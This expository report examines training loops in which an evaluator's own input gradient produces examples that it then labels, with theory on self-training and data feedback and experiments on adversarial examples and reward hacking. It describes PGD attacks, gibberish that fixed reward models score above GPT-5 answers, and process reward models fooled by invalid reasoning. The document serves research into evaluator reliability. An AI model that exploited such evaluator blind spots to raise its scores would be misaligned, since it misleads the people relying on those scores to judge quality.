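# Training on Examples Produced by Climbing a Reward Model's Own Gradient

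## How an evaluator can create and label its own training examples

A reward model is a neural network that takes a piece of work, usually a written answer to a question, and returns a number meant to track how much people would like it. AI developers train reward models on human judgments and then use them in place of human judges, because a network can score millions of answers, far more than a panel of people could. An image classifier that scores how well a picture fits the category "dog" does a related job, as does a language model prompted to act as a judge. All of these are *evaluators*, learned models that score inputs.

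An evaluator normally takes an input and returns a score, but one can also compute how a small change to any part of the input would affect that score. A developer can therefore start with a mediocre answer and repeatedly change it in whatever direction raises the score until the score is high. If the developer then labels the result a "good" example and trains on it, both the example and its grade come from the same evaluator.

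It is unclear whether this does harm. Evaluators score many things accurately, and training on examples with high scores might reinforce that accuracy. But some scores are wrong, and a search for high scores will also tend to find examples that are scored too highly.

### From preference pairs to a single score

People find it easier to say which of two things they prefer than to grade either one consistently. Christiano, Leike and colleagues based the modern set-up on this in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They showed people pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game, asked which was better, and trained a network to predict their choices. The procedure is the same for written answers, with each record holding a prompt $x$, a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$.

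The network's output is one score, $r(x,y)$. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual construction: take a language model and add a small layer that turns its final internal state into a single number. The Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons, then links scores to choices:

$$P(y_c \text{ beats } y_r) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

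Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of 2 points gives about 88%. Elo ratings in chess work similarly. Training adjusts the weights to make people's recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimizing the loss $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))$ averaged over all pairs. The loss is 0.13 for a pair the model gets right by 2 points and 2.13 for a pair it gets wrong by 2 points.

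The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score changes nothing. A high score therefore means little by itself, and anyone who wants to call an answer good has to pick a threshold or compare it with another answer. The formula also doesn't include people's reasons for their choices. If they pick the more confident of two answers often enough, sounding confident will raise an answer's score.

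Some reward models for written answers, for example, overrate a confident tone. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) appended random confidence ratings to answers from a standard benchmark for reward models. They then compared two copies of the same answer, one with a rating of 7 to 10 and the other with 0 to 3. The reward models consistently gave the high-confidence copy the higher score, for both the benchmark's chosen answers and its rejected ones.

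*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports a reward model's average scores for three kinds of phrasing: 4.03 for plain statements, 0.82 for emphatic ones and −1.86 for hedged ones. Human annotators were also biased against hedging and did not favor emphasis. (A reward can be designed to favor emphasis. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) adds one that counts words such as "certainly" and "definitely", up to a cap.) So in the running example, a "confident" answer is mostly one without hedges. False answers without hedges form a *blind spot*, a region of inputs that the evaluator scores high and the true standard scores low.

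### Changing the weights and changing the example

A gradient records how fast some output changes as each adjustable quantity changes. In ordinary training the adjustable quantities are the evaluator's weights, $\theta$. The examples stay put, and each step moves the weights a little way down the loss $L$:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \nabla_\theta L$$

Here $\eta$ is the size of the step. Run backwards, the weights stay put and the example moves up the score:

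$$y \leftarrow y + \eta \, \nabla_y \, r(x,y)$$

The vector $\nabla_y r$ is the *input gradient*, the direction in which changing the input raises the score fastest.

A toy evaluator shows how the gradient with respect to the weights differs from the gradient with respect to the example. It scores an answer as $a + 0.5c$, where $a$ is the answer's accuracy and $c$ is its confidence, while true quality is simply $a$. The gradient of the score with respect to the weights is $(a, c)$, the example itself. The gradient with respect to the example is $(1, 0.5)$, the evaluator's weights. Each step up the input gradient therefore moves the example in the direction of those weights, including the mistaken 0.5 for confidence. With a step size of $\eta = 1$, one step adds 1 to accuracy and 0.5 to confidence, which raises the score by 1.25 and true quality by 1.

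That case is favorable because accuracy is as easy to change as tone. In real prose, accuracy is harder to change. Deleting "probably" takes one edit, but correcting a false date requires information that the evaluator's weights may not contain. If only the tone can change, the score rises without any improvement in quality.

### The loop in four steps

1. Climb. Start from an existing answer and change it until the score is high. The result is an *optimized example*. In the running case, "The bridge probably opened in 1931" becomes "The bridge opened in 1931", whether or not it did.
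2. Label. Record the optimized example as good because its score is high. This is a *self-label*, one that comes from the same evaluator that produced or selected the example. An *outside label* would come from an independent source: a person, a simulator, a checkable answer or a separate model.
3. Retrain. Add the labeled example to the training data and train on it.
4. Repeat, starting from whatever step 3 produced.

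If step 3 trains the same evaluator, that evaluator learns from new pairs in which the unhedged answer beats the hedged one. Those labels are based only on its own earlier scores, and nothing in the pairs separates true unhedged answers from false ones. A developer could instead discard the old evaluator and train a new one from scratch on the optimized examples. The new evaluator doesn't inherit the old weights, so it picks up the old faults only as far as the examples and labels carry them.

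The third possibility is to train a generator, a model that writes answers, while keeping the evaluator *frozen*. This stops the evaluator's error from growing, but the damage from that error can still grow, because each round may shift the generator further towards the kind of text that the evaluator overrates. The versions can also be combined, as in a self-rewarding language model, where one network both writes the answers and grades them.

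### Gradient ascent and its substitutes

Following a gradient is straightforward for images because a pixel's brightness can change in very small steps, such as a thousandth. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) lists this method among the ordinary uses of a reward model with an image generator. The gradient adjusts either the starting noise or a half-finished picture.

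Text consists of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list, so it can't change by arbitrarily small amounts. For example, no token lies one-thousandth of the way from "probably" to "certainly". A language model represents each token as a vector, and one can follow a gradient among those vectors, but it soon leads to points that match no token.

So people who work with text usually climb by other means. In best-of-n sampling they draw n answers from a language model and keep the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning they let the model write answers, score them, and adjust its weights to make the high-scoring ones more probable. Both methods need only the scores. Reinforcement learning usually includes a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, so that the quantity to maximize is

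$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the current model $\pi$ has moved from the starting model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and a larger $\beta$ holds it closer. The penalty is one form of *prior*, a constraint that keeps optimized examples near natural data.

The independent writer Gwern Branwen tried OpenAI's method on tunes in ABC notation, a text format for music, and found the reinforcement learning frustrating and unstable. He also thought it was unnecessary. In 2019–2020 he proposed dropping the agent and running gradient ascent on the text itself, which is possible because the reward model is differentiable. He knew of nobody who had yet tried this with human feedback. More broadly, he complained that people in machine learning nearly always adjust parameters to suit data and a loss, and hardly ever adjust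 the data to suit the parameters, though differentiability permits both.

In his music project, he also let the agent move far from its starting point to see which bad tunes would get high scores, then labeled those tunes himself in the hope of improving the reward model. The agent just found slightly different bad tunes that scored highly. This was one hobbyist's informal trial, but it suggests that labels from outside the reward model may not be enough to correct its errors.

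*∇-Reasoner* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) has since made the climb work on text. A language model writes a full answer, and the method keeps the model's raw scores over the whole vocabulary at each position. These scores are continuous, so gradient steps can adjust them. The method uses the top-scoring token at each position to evaluate the answer, but treats that choice as smooth when computing the gradient. The objective adds the reward model's score to the answer's likelihood under the language model. The likelihood term again serves as a prior, because a reward model is less reliable on text unlike what the language model would write. The method then resamples the next token from the adjusted scores and keeps the change only if the new continuation gets a higher reward.

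On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, the gradient method raised one 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 71.2% to 80.4%, compared with 77.8% for best-of-8 sampling. On the 2025 AIME competition problems, however, it scored 20.0%, below the 22.5% from a majority vote over eight samples. The answers were checked without the reward model, so the MATH-500 result is decent evidence that climbing the reward model's gradient can raise true quality when a prior constrains the climb. No model was trained on the outputs, though, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen in later rounds.

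*GRADE* (Nel, 2026) replaces each sampled token with a smooth approximation so that the reward model's gradient can pass back through it to the generator's weights. This combines the climb and the retraining in one operation.

Wang and colleagues prove an equivalence between gradient ascent and reinforcement learning that helps show how far results from the substitutes carry over. If we treat text as continuous, start from the language model's own samples, and follow the gradient of their objective with a suitable amount of random noise, the samples end up with the same distribution as the output of a model fully optimized by reinforcement learning with a drift penalty. Real text isn't continuous and real training stops early, so the theorem is only a guide, but it is still a reason to count experiments with reinforcement learning as evidence about gradient ascent.

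### Measuring amplification

By 2022 Anthropic, DeepMind and Google were training language models on text that models had written or judged. One Google method asked a model the same question many times and trained it on the answers that most of its attempts agreed on. One concern, raised in 2023, is that fine-tuning a model on its own outputs could amplify its existing failures of capability or alignment. Experiments up to then had found more benefit than harm. Anthropic, for instance, reported that its model's critiques of its own answers were often inaccurate or overstated, but that the revised answers were still generally less harmful.

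A loop shows *amplification* if the evaluator's error, or the harm it does, grows from one round to the next. In a *benign loop*, true quality holds steady or improves over the rounds. The evaluator's own score can't be used to distinguish the two, because step 1 is meant to raise that score and it goes up in both cases.

In the running example, one might set aside a few hundred questions with known answers and never train on them. After each round, one could count the generator's correct answers, then repeat Leng and colleagues' test and record how often the evaluator scores the confident copy of an answer above the doubtful copy. If that share rises, the error is growing. The share is a safer measure than the gap in points because retraining may shift the scale of the scores. For similar reasons, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends judging reward models by their accuracy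 on held-out comparisons, their calibration and their downstream effects. The evaluator's preference for confident prose could well grow while the generator's answers get more accurate, in which case the loop has amplified an error that is benign for now.

The standard has to be one that the loop never uses. Nel reports a test reward of 0.763 for GRADE against 0.510 for a common reinforcement-learning method, on movie-review prompts held out from training. But that reward is still the optimized reward model's score, so the comparison shows which method raises the score more and can't reveal the reward model's blind spots. *Test-Time Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Null-Text Embedding Optimisation* (2025) does better by plotting the reward it optimizes against scores from reward models it doesn't optimize. Even those models may share a fault if they learned from people with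 similar tastes. Human raters can share it as well. An answer key would be a good standard for the confident-tone example, but a panel of annotators would be a poor one because of the bias against hedging.

Christiano and colleagues had the advantage of knowing the true reward for their tasks, which they hid from the agent and used for measurement. When their reward predictor learned only from comparisons gathered at the start of training, the agent sometimes maximized the predicted reward by behaving bizarrely. In the video game Pong, it learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to very long rallies. To address this, they kept collecting human comparisons as the agent's behavior changed, so every round included labels from outside the reward predictor.

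Few studies run all four steps with self-labels throughout. Most of the evidence comes from work that stops partway or changes a step:

| Kind of study | Climb | Self-label | Retrain | Repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory of self-labeled examples | assumed | yes | yes | in some |
| Searches against a fixed evaluator | yes | no | no | no |
| Fresh classifiers trained on optimized examples | yes | yes | a new evaluator | rarely |
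| Image generators steered by a gradient | yes | in some | in some, the generator | in some |
| Design problems with a learned scorer | yes | in some | the evaluator | often |
| Reward models retrained on pairs they chose | by selection | yes | the evaluator | in some |
| Language models that grade themselves | by sampling | yes | generator and judge together | yes |
| Experiments that change the labeler | yes | varies by design | yes | in some |

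## Theory: what a self-labeled example does to the evaluator

Logistic regression, one of the simplest trainable classifiers, is enough to show what a single self-labeled example does. It multiplies each feature of an input $x$ by a weight, adds the products to get a score $w \cdot x$, and converts the score into a probability that the input is good, $p = \sigma(w \cdot x)$. Training on an example with label $y$ (1 for good, 0 for bad) means reducing the loss

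$$L = -y \log p - (1-y) \log (1-p)$$

The derivative of $\sigma(z)$ is $\sigma(z)(1-\sigma(z))$, so most terms cancel and the gradient with respect to the weights is $-(y-p)\,x$. One training step with step size $\eta$ is therefore

$$w \leftarrow w + \eta\,\big(y - \sigma(w \cdot x)\big)\,x$$

The weights move along the example itself, by an amount that depends on the gap between the label and the evaluator's current output.

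### Soft and hard self-labels

A *soft* self-label is the evaluator's own probability. If the evaluator gives an answer a probability of 0.95 and the developer records 0.95 as the label, the gap between prediction and label is zero. Training on the example then doesn't change the weights, even if 0.95 is very wrong.

A *hard* self-label rounds the probability to 1. The gap is then $1 - \sigma(w \cdot x)$, which is 0.5 at a score of 0, 0.047 at a score of 3 and 0.0025 at a score of 6. A self-label therefore changes the evaluator less when the evaluator is already confident.

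One can also draw the label at random, choosing 1 with probability $p$. Each label is hard, but the labels average to $p$, so the average update is zero, as with a soft label.

### Two climbs and three updates

In the earlier toy example, the evaluator puts weight on both accuracy and confidence, but only accuracy matters to true quality. Doubling its weights gives $w = (2, 1)$, with accuracy first and confidence second.

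Suppose a neutral answer starts at $(0, 0)$ and both features can change freely. The answer climbs in the direction of the weights, as before, and reaches a score of 3 at $(1.2, 0.6)$. Labeling it good adds a small multiple of $(1.2, 0.6)$ to the weights, which already point that way. If $\eta = 0.1$, both weights grow by 0.28%, and so does every score. The evaluator becomes slightly more confident but ranks all answers the same way.

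A false answer at $(-1, 0)$ scores −2, so the evaluator correctly rejects it. If only the tone can change, climbing the gradient moves the answer to $(-1, 5)$, where it is still false but scores 3. Training on the hard self-label then lowers the weight on accuracy and raises the weight on confidence. The last row of the table shows what happens if someone instead checks the answer and labels it bad.

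| Example and label | Change in accuracy weight | Change in confidence weight | Confidence weight as a share of accuracy weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free climb to (1.2, 0.6), self-label 1 | +0.0057 | +0.0028 | 0.500 (unchanged) |
| False answer at (−1, 5), self-label 1 | −0.0047 | +0.0237 | 0.513 |
| False answer at (−1, 5), outside label 0 | +0.0953 | −0.4763 | 0.250 |

For an example with score $s$, the outside label moves the weights $\sigma(s)/(1-\sigma(s)) = e^s$ times as far as the self-label, in the opposite direction. That is about 20 times as far at a score of 3 and about 400 times as far at a score of 6.

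So the correction the evaluator misses can be much larger than the error it adds. Labeling the same example honestly would have halved the relative weight on confidence. The self-label barely changes the evaluator, so someone who only compared it before and after might call the loop harmless. The missed correction counts as a loss only if an outside label was a realistic alternative. A developer who would otherwise have done no further training loses only the 0.024.

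With a hard self-label, an example that barely passes the threshold does more damage to the evaluator than one that climbs far above it. The false answer's push on the confidence weight is largest when the score is near 0. The push there is 0.1, four times the push at a score of 3.

Repetition matters more than any single step. If the developer trains on the same false answer repeatedly, its score rises and the updates shrink, so the confidence weight takes nearly 100 steps to go from 1 to 1.5. If the developer instead makes a new climb each round and stops it at a score of 3, the evaluator's confidence in the new example never exceeds 95%. The updates then shrink much more slowly, and the same increase takes about 27 rounds.

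For a reward model trained on pairs, $x$ becomes the difference between the two answers' features. If the pair consists of the false answer before and after its climb, the difference is $(0, 5)$. Accuracy cancels out, so the update changes only the confidence weight.

The input gradient of a deep network isn't simply its weight vector, so even a free climb could change the ranking. The update for soft self-labels is still zero, because it depends only on the gap between label and output.

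### Repeated training on soft labels

The zero update applies to an evaluator that continues from its current weights. Self-distillation instead fits a new model of the same design to the first model's predictions on the training inputs. *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space* (Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett, 2020) analyzes what happens when this is repeated. Each model in the analysis is the simplest function, for instance the smoothest, whose average squared error on its training labels is at most $\epsilon$.

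The labels on the training set can be split into independent patterns, some of which the model fits more easily than others. Each round multiplies pattern $k$ by

$$\frac{d_k}{c_t + d_k}$$

where $d_k$ measures how easily the model fits the pattern and $c_t > 0$ depends on the error tolerance and on how much of the labels is left. If $c_t$ stayed at 1, a pattern with $d_k = 9$ would keep 66% of its size after four rounds and one with $d_k = 1$ would keep 6%. Self-distillation thus acts like regularization, a penalty on complicated functions, that gets stronger with every round.

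This can help at first, because noise in the labels often produces patterns that are hard to fit. Later rounds also gradually remove real patterns, until a function equal to zero everywhere fits the labels within the tolerance. Mobahi and colleagues trained neural networks on two standard sets of small photographs and found that test accuracy rose for some rounds and then declined. If the tolerance is zero, each model reproduces its labels perfectly and nothing changes between rounds, which matches the zero update above.

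This process doesn't check patterns against the truth. If the whole training set favors confident prose, the evaluator would probably learn that preference easily, so the preference would outlast many subtler and more accurate patterns.

Mobahi and colleagues reuse the original training inputs. In the loop of this report the inputs are new, and Dang, Patil and Rinaldo (2026), in *Prediction-Only Distillation in Linear and Logistic Regression*, come closer to that. In their set-up a fixed "teacher" labels fresh inputs, which may come from a different distribution than its training data, and a "student" learns from those labels alone. The student can beat the teacher but can also do substantially worse. They then mix the two predictions:

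$$f = (1-\xi)\, f_{\text{teacher}} + \xi\, f_{\text{student}}$$

For linear regression with a penalty on large weights, they prove that the best mixture is strictly better than the teacher for almost every choice of penalties. But the best $\xi$ can be negative, which means moving away from what the student learned. A small set of independently labeled examples is enough to determine $\xi$, but the teacher's outputs on unlabeled data are not. So self-labels can contain useful information about how to improve the evaluator, but they aren't enough to determine which direction is an improvement.

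### When hard self-labels correct errors

Hard self-labels can improve a classifier if its errors are scattered. *Retraining with Predicted Hard Labels Provably Increases Model Accuracy* (Das, Dhillon and colleagues, 2024) studies a classifier trained on data in which a random share of the labels are flipped. The random flips partly cancel out in training, so the classifier can be right about many examples whose given labels were wrong. Retraining it on its own predictions then provably raises accuracy if the labels are noisy enough and the amount of data falls within a certain range. In one simulation with well-separated classes, accuracy rose from 89% to 97.67%, but there was no gain with poorly separated classes.

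Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, extend this kind of result to deep networks. They count two inputs as neighbors if small changes, such as cropping an image, could turn both into the same thing. Their main assumption, *expansion*, is that any small set $V$ of examples within a class has a neighborhood several times its size:

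$$P_i(\text{neighborhood of } V) \ge \min\{c\,P_i(V),\, 1\}$$

where $P_i$ is the natural distribution of class $i$ and $c$ is the expansion factor. A small set of wrongly labeled examples then has many correctly labeled neighbors. If training also rewards the new classifier for treating neighbors alike, it has to give up either a few wrong labels or a larger number of correct ones, and it fits the labels better by giving up the wrong ones.

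The theorem requires that the first classifier mislabel less than a third of every class and that $c$ exceed 3. The new classifier's error is then at most

$$\frac{2}{c-1} \times (\text{old error}) + \frac{2c}{c-1}\,\mu$$

where $\mu$ is the share of examples with a neighboring variant in another class. With an old error of 10%, $c = 6$ and $\mu = 0.1\%$, the bound is 4.24%. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) adapts the argument to labelers that leave some inputs unlabeled, where the original bound is of little use because it needs labels on nearly everything.

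The toy evaluator can also correct itself when trained on natural inputs. Suppose it scores two true answers, one confident at $(2, 1)$ and one hedged at $(2, -1)$. Their scores are 5 and 3, so it labels both "good". It assigns the hedged answer a lower probability of being good, so that answer produces an update about seven times as large, which lowers the confidence weight. At $\eta = 0.1$, the two updates together raise the accuracy weight by 0.011 and lower the confidence weight by 0.004. The false answer also had a hard self-label, but training on it had the opposite effect.

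Chen, Wei and colleagues (2020) prove a general version of this in *Self-training Avoids Using Spurious Features Under Domain Shift*. Their linear classifier relies partly on a spurious feature, which correlated with the label in the original training data but is unrelated to it in the new, unlabeled data. Self-training on the new data drives the weight on that feature to zero if the classes are well separated and the classifier starts out fairly accurate and not too reliant on the feature.

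Otherwise the confidence weight may grow. Two answers at $(0, 1)$ and $(0, -1)$ differ only in tone, so the toy evaluator labels the confident one good and the hedged one bad, and the confidence weight rises by 0.054. Chen and colleagues found a similar reversal, in which a slightly stronger initial bias made self-training amplify the bias instead of correcting it. They used images of handwritten digits whose color usually matched the digit in the original data but not in the new data. With a 95% match, self-training raised a network's accuracy on the new data from 82% to 91%, but with a 97% match, it lowered accuracy from 72% to 67%.

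*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) helps explain why self-training tolerates so many wrong labels. It examines language models trained to agree with the majority vote among their own answers. At practical batch sizes, a question's own gradient accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question, so a wrong label hardly affects the question it belongs to. Errors matter if they push the weights in a common direction across many questions. In five models they mostly didn't, and the update from majority votes pointed the same way as the update from correct answers, within measurement error.

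In the logistic update, a hundred equal pushes add up to a hundred times one push if they share a direction, but typically only about ten times one push if their directions are random.

### Bias over many rounds

Developers seldom train on self-labels alone. *Optimal Unconstrained Self-Distillation in Ridge Regression* (2026) separates recursive schemes, in which each round builds on the last round's predictions, from anchored schemes that mix the original labels back in every time. Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, analyze a case between the two, in which each round adds $m$ new examples labeled by people and $k$ labeled by the current model. They track a bias, such as the share of images that the model labels as dogs. If training never shifts the bias by more than $\delta$ from its level in the training data, then the model's bias stays within

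$$\frac{m+k}{m}\,\delta$$

of the human level forever. With 80% model labels the multiplier is 5, and with 50% it is 2. With no human labels the bound is infinite. A sharper version in the same theorem then also grows without limit, though only with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

Whether $\delta$ is small depends on how the model turns its probabilities into labels. Suppose two thirds of a set of indistinguishable photographs show nurses and one third show doctors. A classifier that always picks the likelier label will label them all nurses, so the next dataset will contain too many nurses. If the classifier instead samples labels from its probabilities, the proportion will stay at two thirds. This is the zero average update described earlier, applied to a whole dataset.

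The experiments mostly fit the theory:

- An image classifier began with a dataset that was half dogs. After 90 rounds with 80% model labels, its share of dog predictions had risen by only 0.8 percentage points. Its accuracy rose by 1.6 points, thanks to the growing dataset, so the bias grew while the classifier got better.
- A model that labeled people's roles in photographs started with a large $\delta$. In activities where 70% of the people in the data were women, it predicted women 90% of the time at the start and 97% after 16 rounds.
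- A small language model completed sentences and retrained on the results. With random sampling, the average number of quotation marks, a sign of repetitive text, went from 0.4 to 0.6 in 13 rounds. With beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation, it went from 2.5 to 5.7 and broke through the predicted bound.

Beam search is the closest of these to climbing, since it searches for outputs that the model itself scores highly. It was also the least stable. But the prompts still came from a fixed collection.

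### Confidence without truth

In *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) study a language model that trains without outside labels. In each round, the model samples pairs of answers, marks the answer in each pair to which it assigns higher probability as preferred, and trains on those preferences with a penalty for moving too far. The researchers prove that the influence of a poor starting model decays exponentially with the number of rounds, and present this as a safeguard against a flawed model amplifying its own biases.

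The theorem doesn't support that reading. It defines a round as a failure if the model assigns too little probability to its own favorite answer, whether or not that answer is correct. A model that becomes certain of a false answer therefore counts as a success. Fu and colleagues note that the early rounds don't aim to fit any external preference.

One can see what is happening from their objective. If $\pi_t(y)$ is the probability of answer $y$ in round $t$, the exact optimum for the next round is

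$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_t(y)^{1+\beta}$$

where a larger $\beta$ means a weaker penalty. With two possible answers and $\beta = 1$, a 60–40 preference becomes 69–31 after one round and 84–16 after two. The order never changes. This is the free climb again: more confidence and the same ranking.

The formula leaves out how real training also affects other questions. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026), models trained on single problems with their own reward mostly became surer of their initial answer, right or wrong. A few switched from right to wrong or from wrong to right, depending largely on whether the highest-reward sample was usually correct. This sharpening could still improve performance on problems outside the training set.

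### Inputs that depend on the evaluator

The guarantees for self-training and data feedback all assume that the evaluator does not influence which inputs it receives. Wei and colleagues take unlabeled inputs from the natural distribution. Taori and Hashimoto keep the input distribution fixed across rounds, arguing that an image-tagging model is unlikely to change which photographs people take. Dang and colleagues allow a different distribution but choose it independently of the teacher. Climbing breaks this assumption because the location of an optimized example depends on the evaluator's weights.

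Several other assumptions also fail. If every false answer climbs until the evaluator accepts it, the evaluator mislabels 100% of that class, and Wei and colleagues allow less than a third. Nearby answers can't correct these labels, since an answer at $(-1, 4.9)$ gets the same wrong label as one at $(-1, 5)$. Chen and colleagues assume that the spurious feature is unrelated to the true label and varies in both directions. But climbing removes the hedges from both true and false answers, and the hedged true answers were the ones that lowered the confidence weight. The errors are also no longer scattered, because every free climb in a linear evaluator goes in the same direction. A prior would weaken all of these objections, but it would have to be strict enough to keep most false answers from crossing the threshold.

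Theories of learning from adversarial perturbations and of gradient-guided image generation do treat optimized inputs, though for other kinds of loop. A more general framework is *Performative Prediction* (2020), which allows the data to change in response to the model. Its main theorem, as *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) restates it, says that repeated retraining settles at a single stable point if

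$$\epsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is how far the data move per unit of change in the weights, $\gamma$ measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum, and $\beta$ bounds how fast the loss's gradient can change. Retraining no longer changes the weights at a stable point, but those weights may still be bad.

The false answer doesn't meet even this condition. To reach a score of 3, it needs a confidence of 5 when the confidence weight is 1, and about 5.6 when the weight is 0.9. The example therefore moves more than five times as far as the weights do, while $\gamma/\beta$ is at most 1. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the loop settles, though this doesn't prove that it diverges.

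*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) studies retraining when the model strongly influences its data. It assumes that at least a small part of the prediction target, such as an item's intrinsic quality, doesn't depend on the model. Retraining can then be drawn toward that part even if the model's influence on the target is far larger. The analysis also extends to models that change the inputs. Self-labels alone give the target no independent part, but having people label even a small share of each round's examples adds one.

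## What climbing the score finds in a fixed evaluator

In the toy example, climbing raised a false answer to a high score. To test whether real climbs end at such inputs, researchers can hold an evaluator fixed, climb its score and examine the results, without any retraining. They have done this with image classifiers for over a decade, and more recently with reward models.

### Adversarial examples

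In 2014, Szegedy and colleagues reported that changes too small for people to notice could make a leading image classifier confidently misidentify a photograph. Researchers call such altered inputs *adversarial examples*. The same altered photographs often fooled other networks, including ones with different designs and training data, according to *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026). Fort and Whitaker (2025) write in *Direct Ascent Synthesis* that the discovery grew out of attempts to run a network backwards and recover a picture from its internal representation.

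The standard way to find adversarial examples is *projected gradient descent*:

1. Start from a natural picture and set a limit $\epsilon$ on how far each pixel value may move. A common choice is 8/255, or 8 steps on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255.
2. Compute the gradient of the classifier's loss with respect to the pixels, and move every pixel by a small amount $\alpha$ in whichever direction raises the loss.
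3. Project: if a pixel has moved further than $\epsilon$ from its original value, put it back at the limit.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, use 50 rounds with $\alpha = \epsilon/4$.

In symbols,

$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi\Big(x^{(t)} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x^{(t)}, y)\big)\Big)$$

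where $y$ is the correct label and $\Pi$ is the projection. Despite the name, the picture climbs the loss. If it climbs the score for a chosen class instead, this is the first step of the loop, except that the loop needn't keep the example so close to its starting point.

Goodfellow and colleagues soon proposed a reason such small changes matter. Suppose a classifier's score is a weighted sum of the 3,072 numbers in a small color picture, and every weight is 0.1 or −0.1. Changing each number by 8/255 in a random direction typically shifts the score by about 0.17. Changing each number by the same amount in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the score by 9.6, because the small effects add up. Real networks are only roughly linear. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) also object, in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, that linearity can't easily explain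 why many small steps work better than one large one.

The limit $\epsilon$ keeps an adversarial example extremely close to a natural photograph, but the classifier still gets it wrong, so pixel-by-pixel closeness is a poor prior.

The result of a climb also depends on how the evaluator was trained. Madry and colleagues trained a classifier of handwritten digits on adversarial examples with their correct labels, a method called adversarial training. *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, an essay, describes how attacks on this classifier make changes that people recognize, such as erasing part of the loop of a 9 to turn it into a 4 or a 7. In a later experiment with photographs, attacks on adversarially trained classifiers also changed the judgments of people who saw them for less than a second.

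### Gibberish with high rewards

In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to maximize a fixed reward model's score, with nothing to keep the text readable and no penalty for drifting. They used reinforcement learning on the scores alone, without input gradients. The main reward model they targeted ranked first on RewardBench 2, a standard benchmark. They ran two versions of the search, sampled eight outputs for each of 100 prompts, and compared the scores with those of GPT-5's answers and of random tokens.

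| Text | Top-ranked model: mean score | Share above GPT-5's answer | Second reward model: mean score | Share above GPT-5's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | +17.48 | – | +8.12 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% | −7.94 | 1% |
| Gibberish, first search | +33.64 | 97.6% | +16.86 | 97.9% |
| Gibberish, second search | +43.78 | 100% | +14.81 | 92.9% |

For a prompt asking for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog, the second search produced repeated programming terms mixed with fragments of several languages. The top-ranked model scored this text at +43.75 and GPT-5's story at +30.63.

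The random baseline rules out the simple explanation that reward models give erratic scores to anything unlike their training data. Random tokens are very unlike that data, and they scored far below GPT-5's answers. The second search's outputs before training were also gibberish, and they averaged −18.15 on the top-ranked model. So this model correctly gives low scores to most nonsense, and finding the exceptions takes a search, because a test on randomly chosen inputs would miss them.

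Searches that do use input gradients on text have had mixed results. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) used the gradient to propose token swaps in short answers to the question "What is the best thing ever?" One search started from a row of x's and ended with a string that praised "authentic Love" and closed with "Keep it imperfections beautiful Cheers friend!" The string is ungrammatical but legible and on topic. This search used a different reward model and an answer of only about 20 tokens. Length may explain part of the contrast, because outputs from Zhang and colleagues' first search averaged above +30 at the full 2,048 tokens but only about +7 when cut to 1,792.

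*Reward Under Attack* (2026) studies process reward models, which score the individual steps of a chain of reasoning. Gradient-based search raised their scores for invalid reasoning. When the researchers trained language models to maximize the reward models' scores, the scores became nearly perfect while the share of correct answers stagnated.

Climbing doesn't expose the opposite error, a score that is too low, because a search for high scores moves away from whatever the evaluator underrates. Christian and colleagues compared ten reward models with the votes of internet users on about 7,500 things and concepts. The users ranked "Black people" around 203rd, while the reward models' average rank was about 6,591st. Optimized examples would rarely mention what the evaluator underrates, so even honest labels on those examples would do little to correct the error.

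### How the form of an image acts as a prior

Climbing can also produce good examples from an ordinary evaluator, but it did not with CLIP, which scores how well a picture matches a caption. For a simple caption, natural photographs score around 0.3 and random noise around 0.25. Salvatore and colleagues started from noise and climbed the gradient on the pixels until the score reached 0.6, but the results still looked like noise. A caption of random letters worked just as well as "a photo of a bedroom".

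Fort and Whitaker climbed the same kind of CLIP model and got recognizable pictures of erupting volcanoes and of Cambridge on a winter night. The main difference was in how they represented the image. They wrote it as a sum of components $P_r$ at many resolutions, from a single block of color (1×1) to full detail (224×224):

$$I = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\tanh\Big(\sum_r \mathrm{resize}(P_r)\Big)$$

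The $\tanh$ function keeps brightness within the valid range. The climb adjusts all the components at once.

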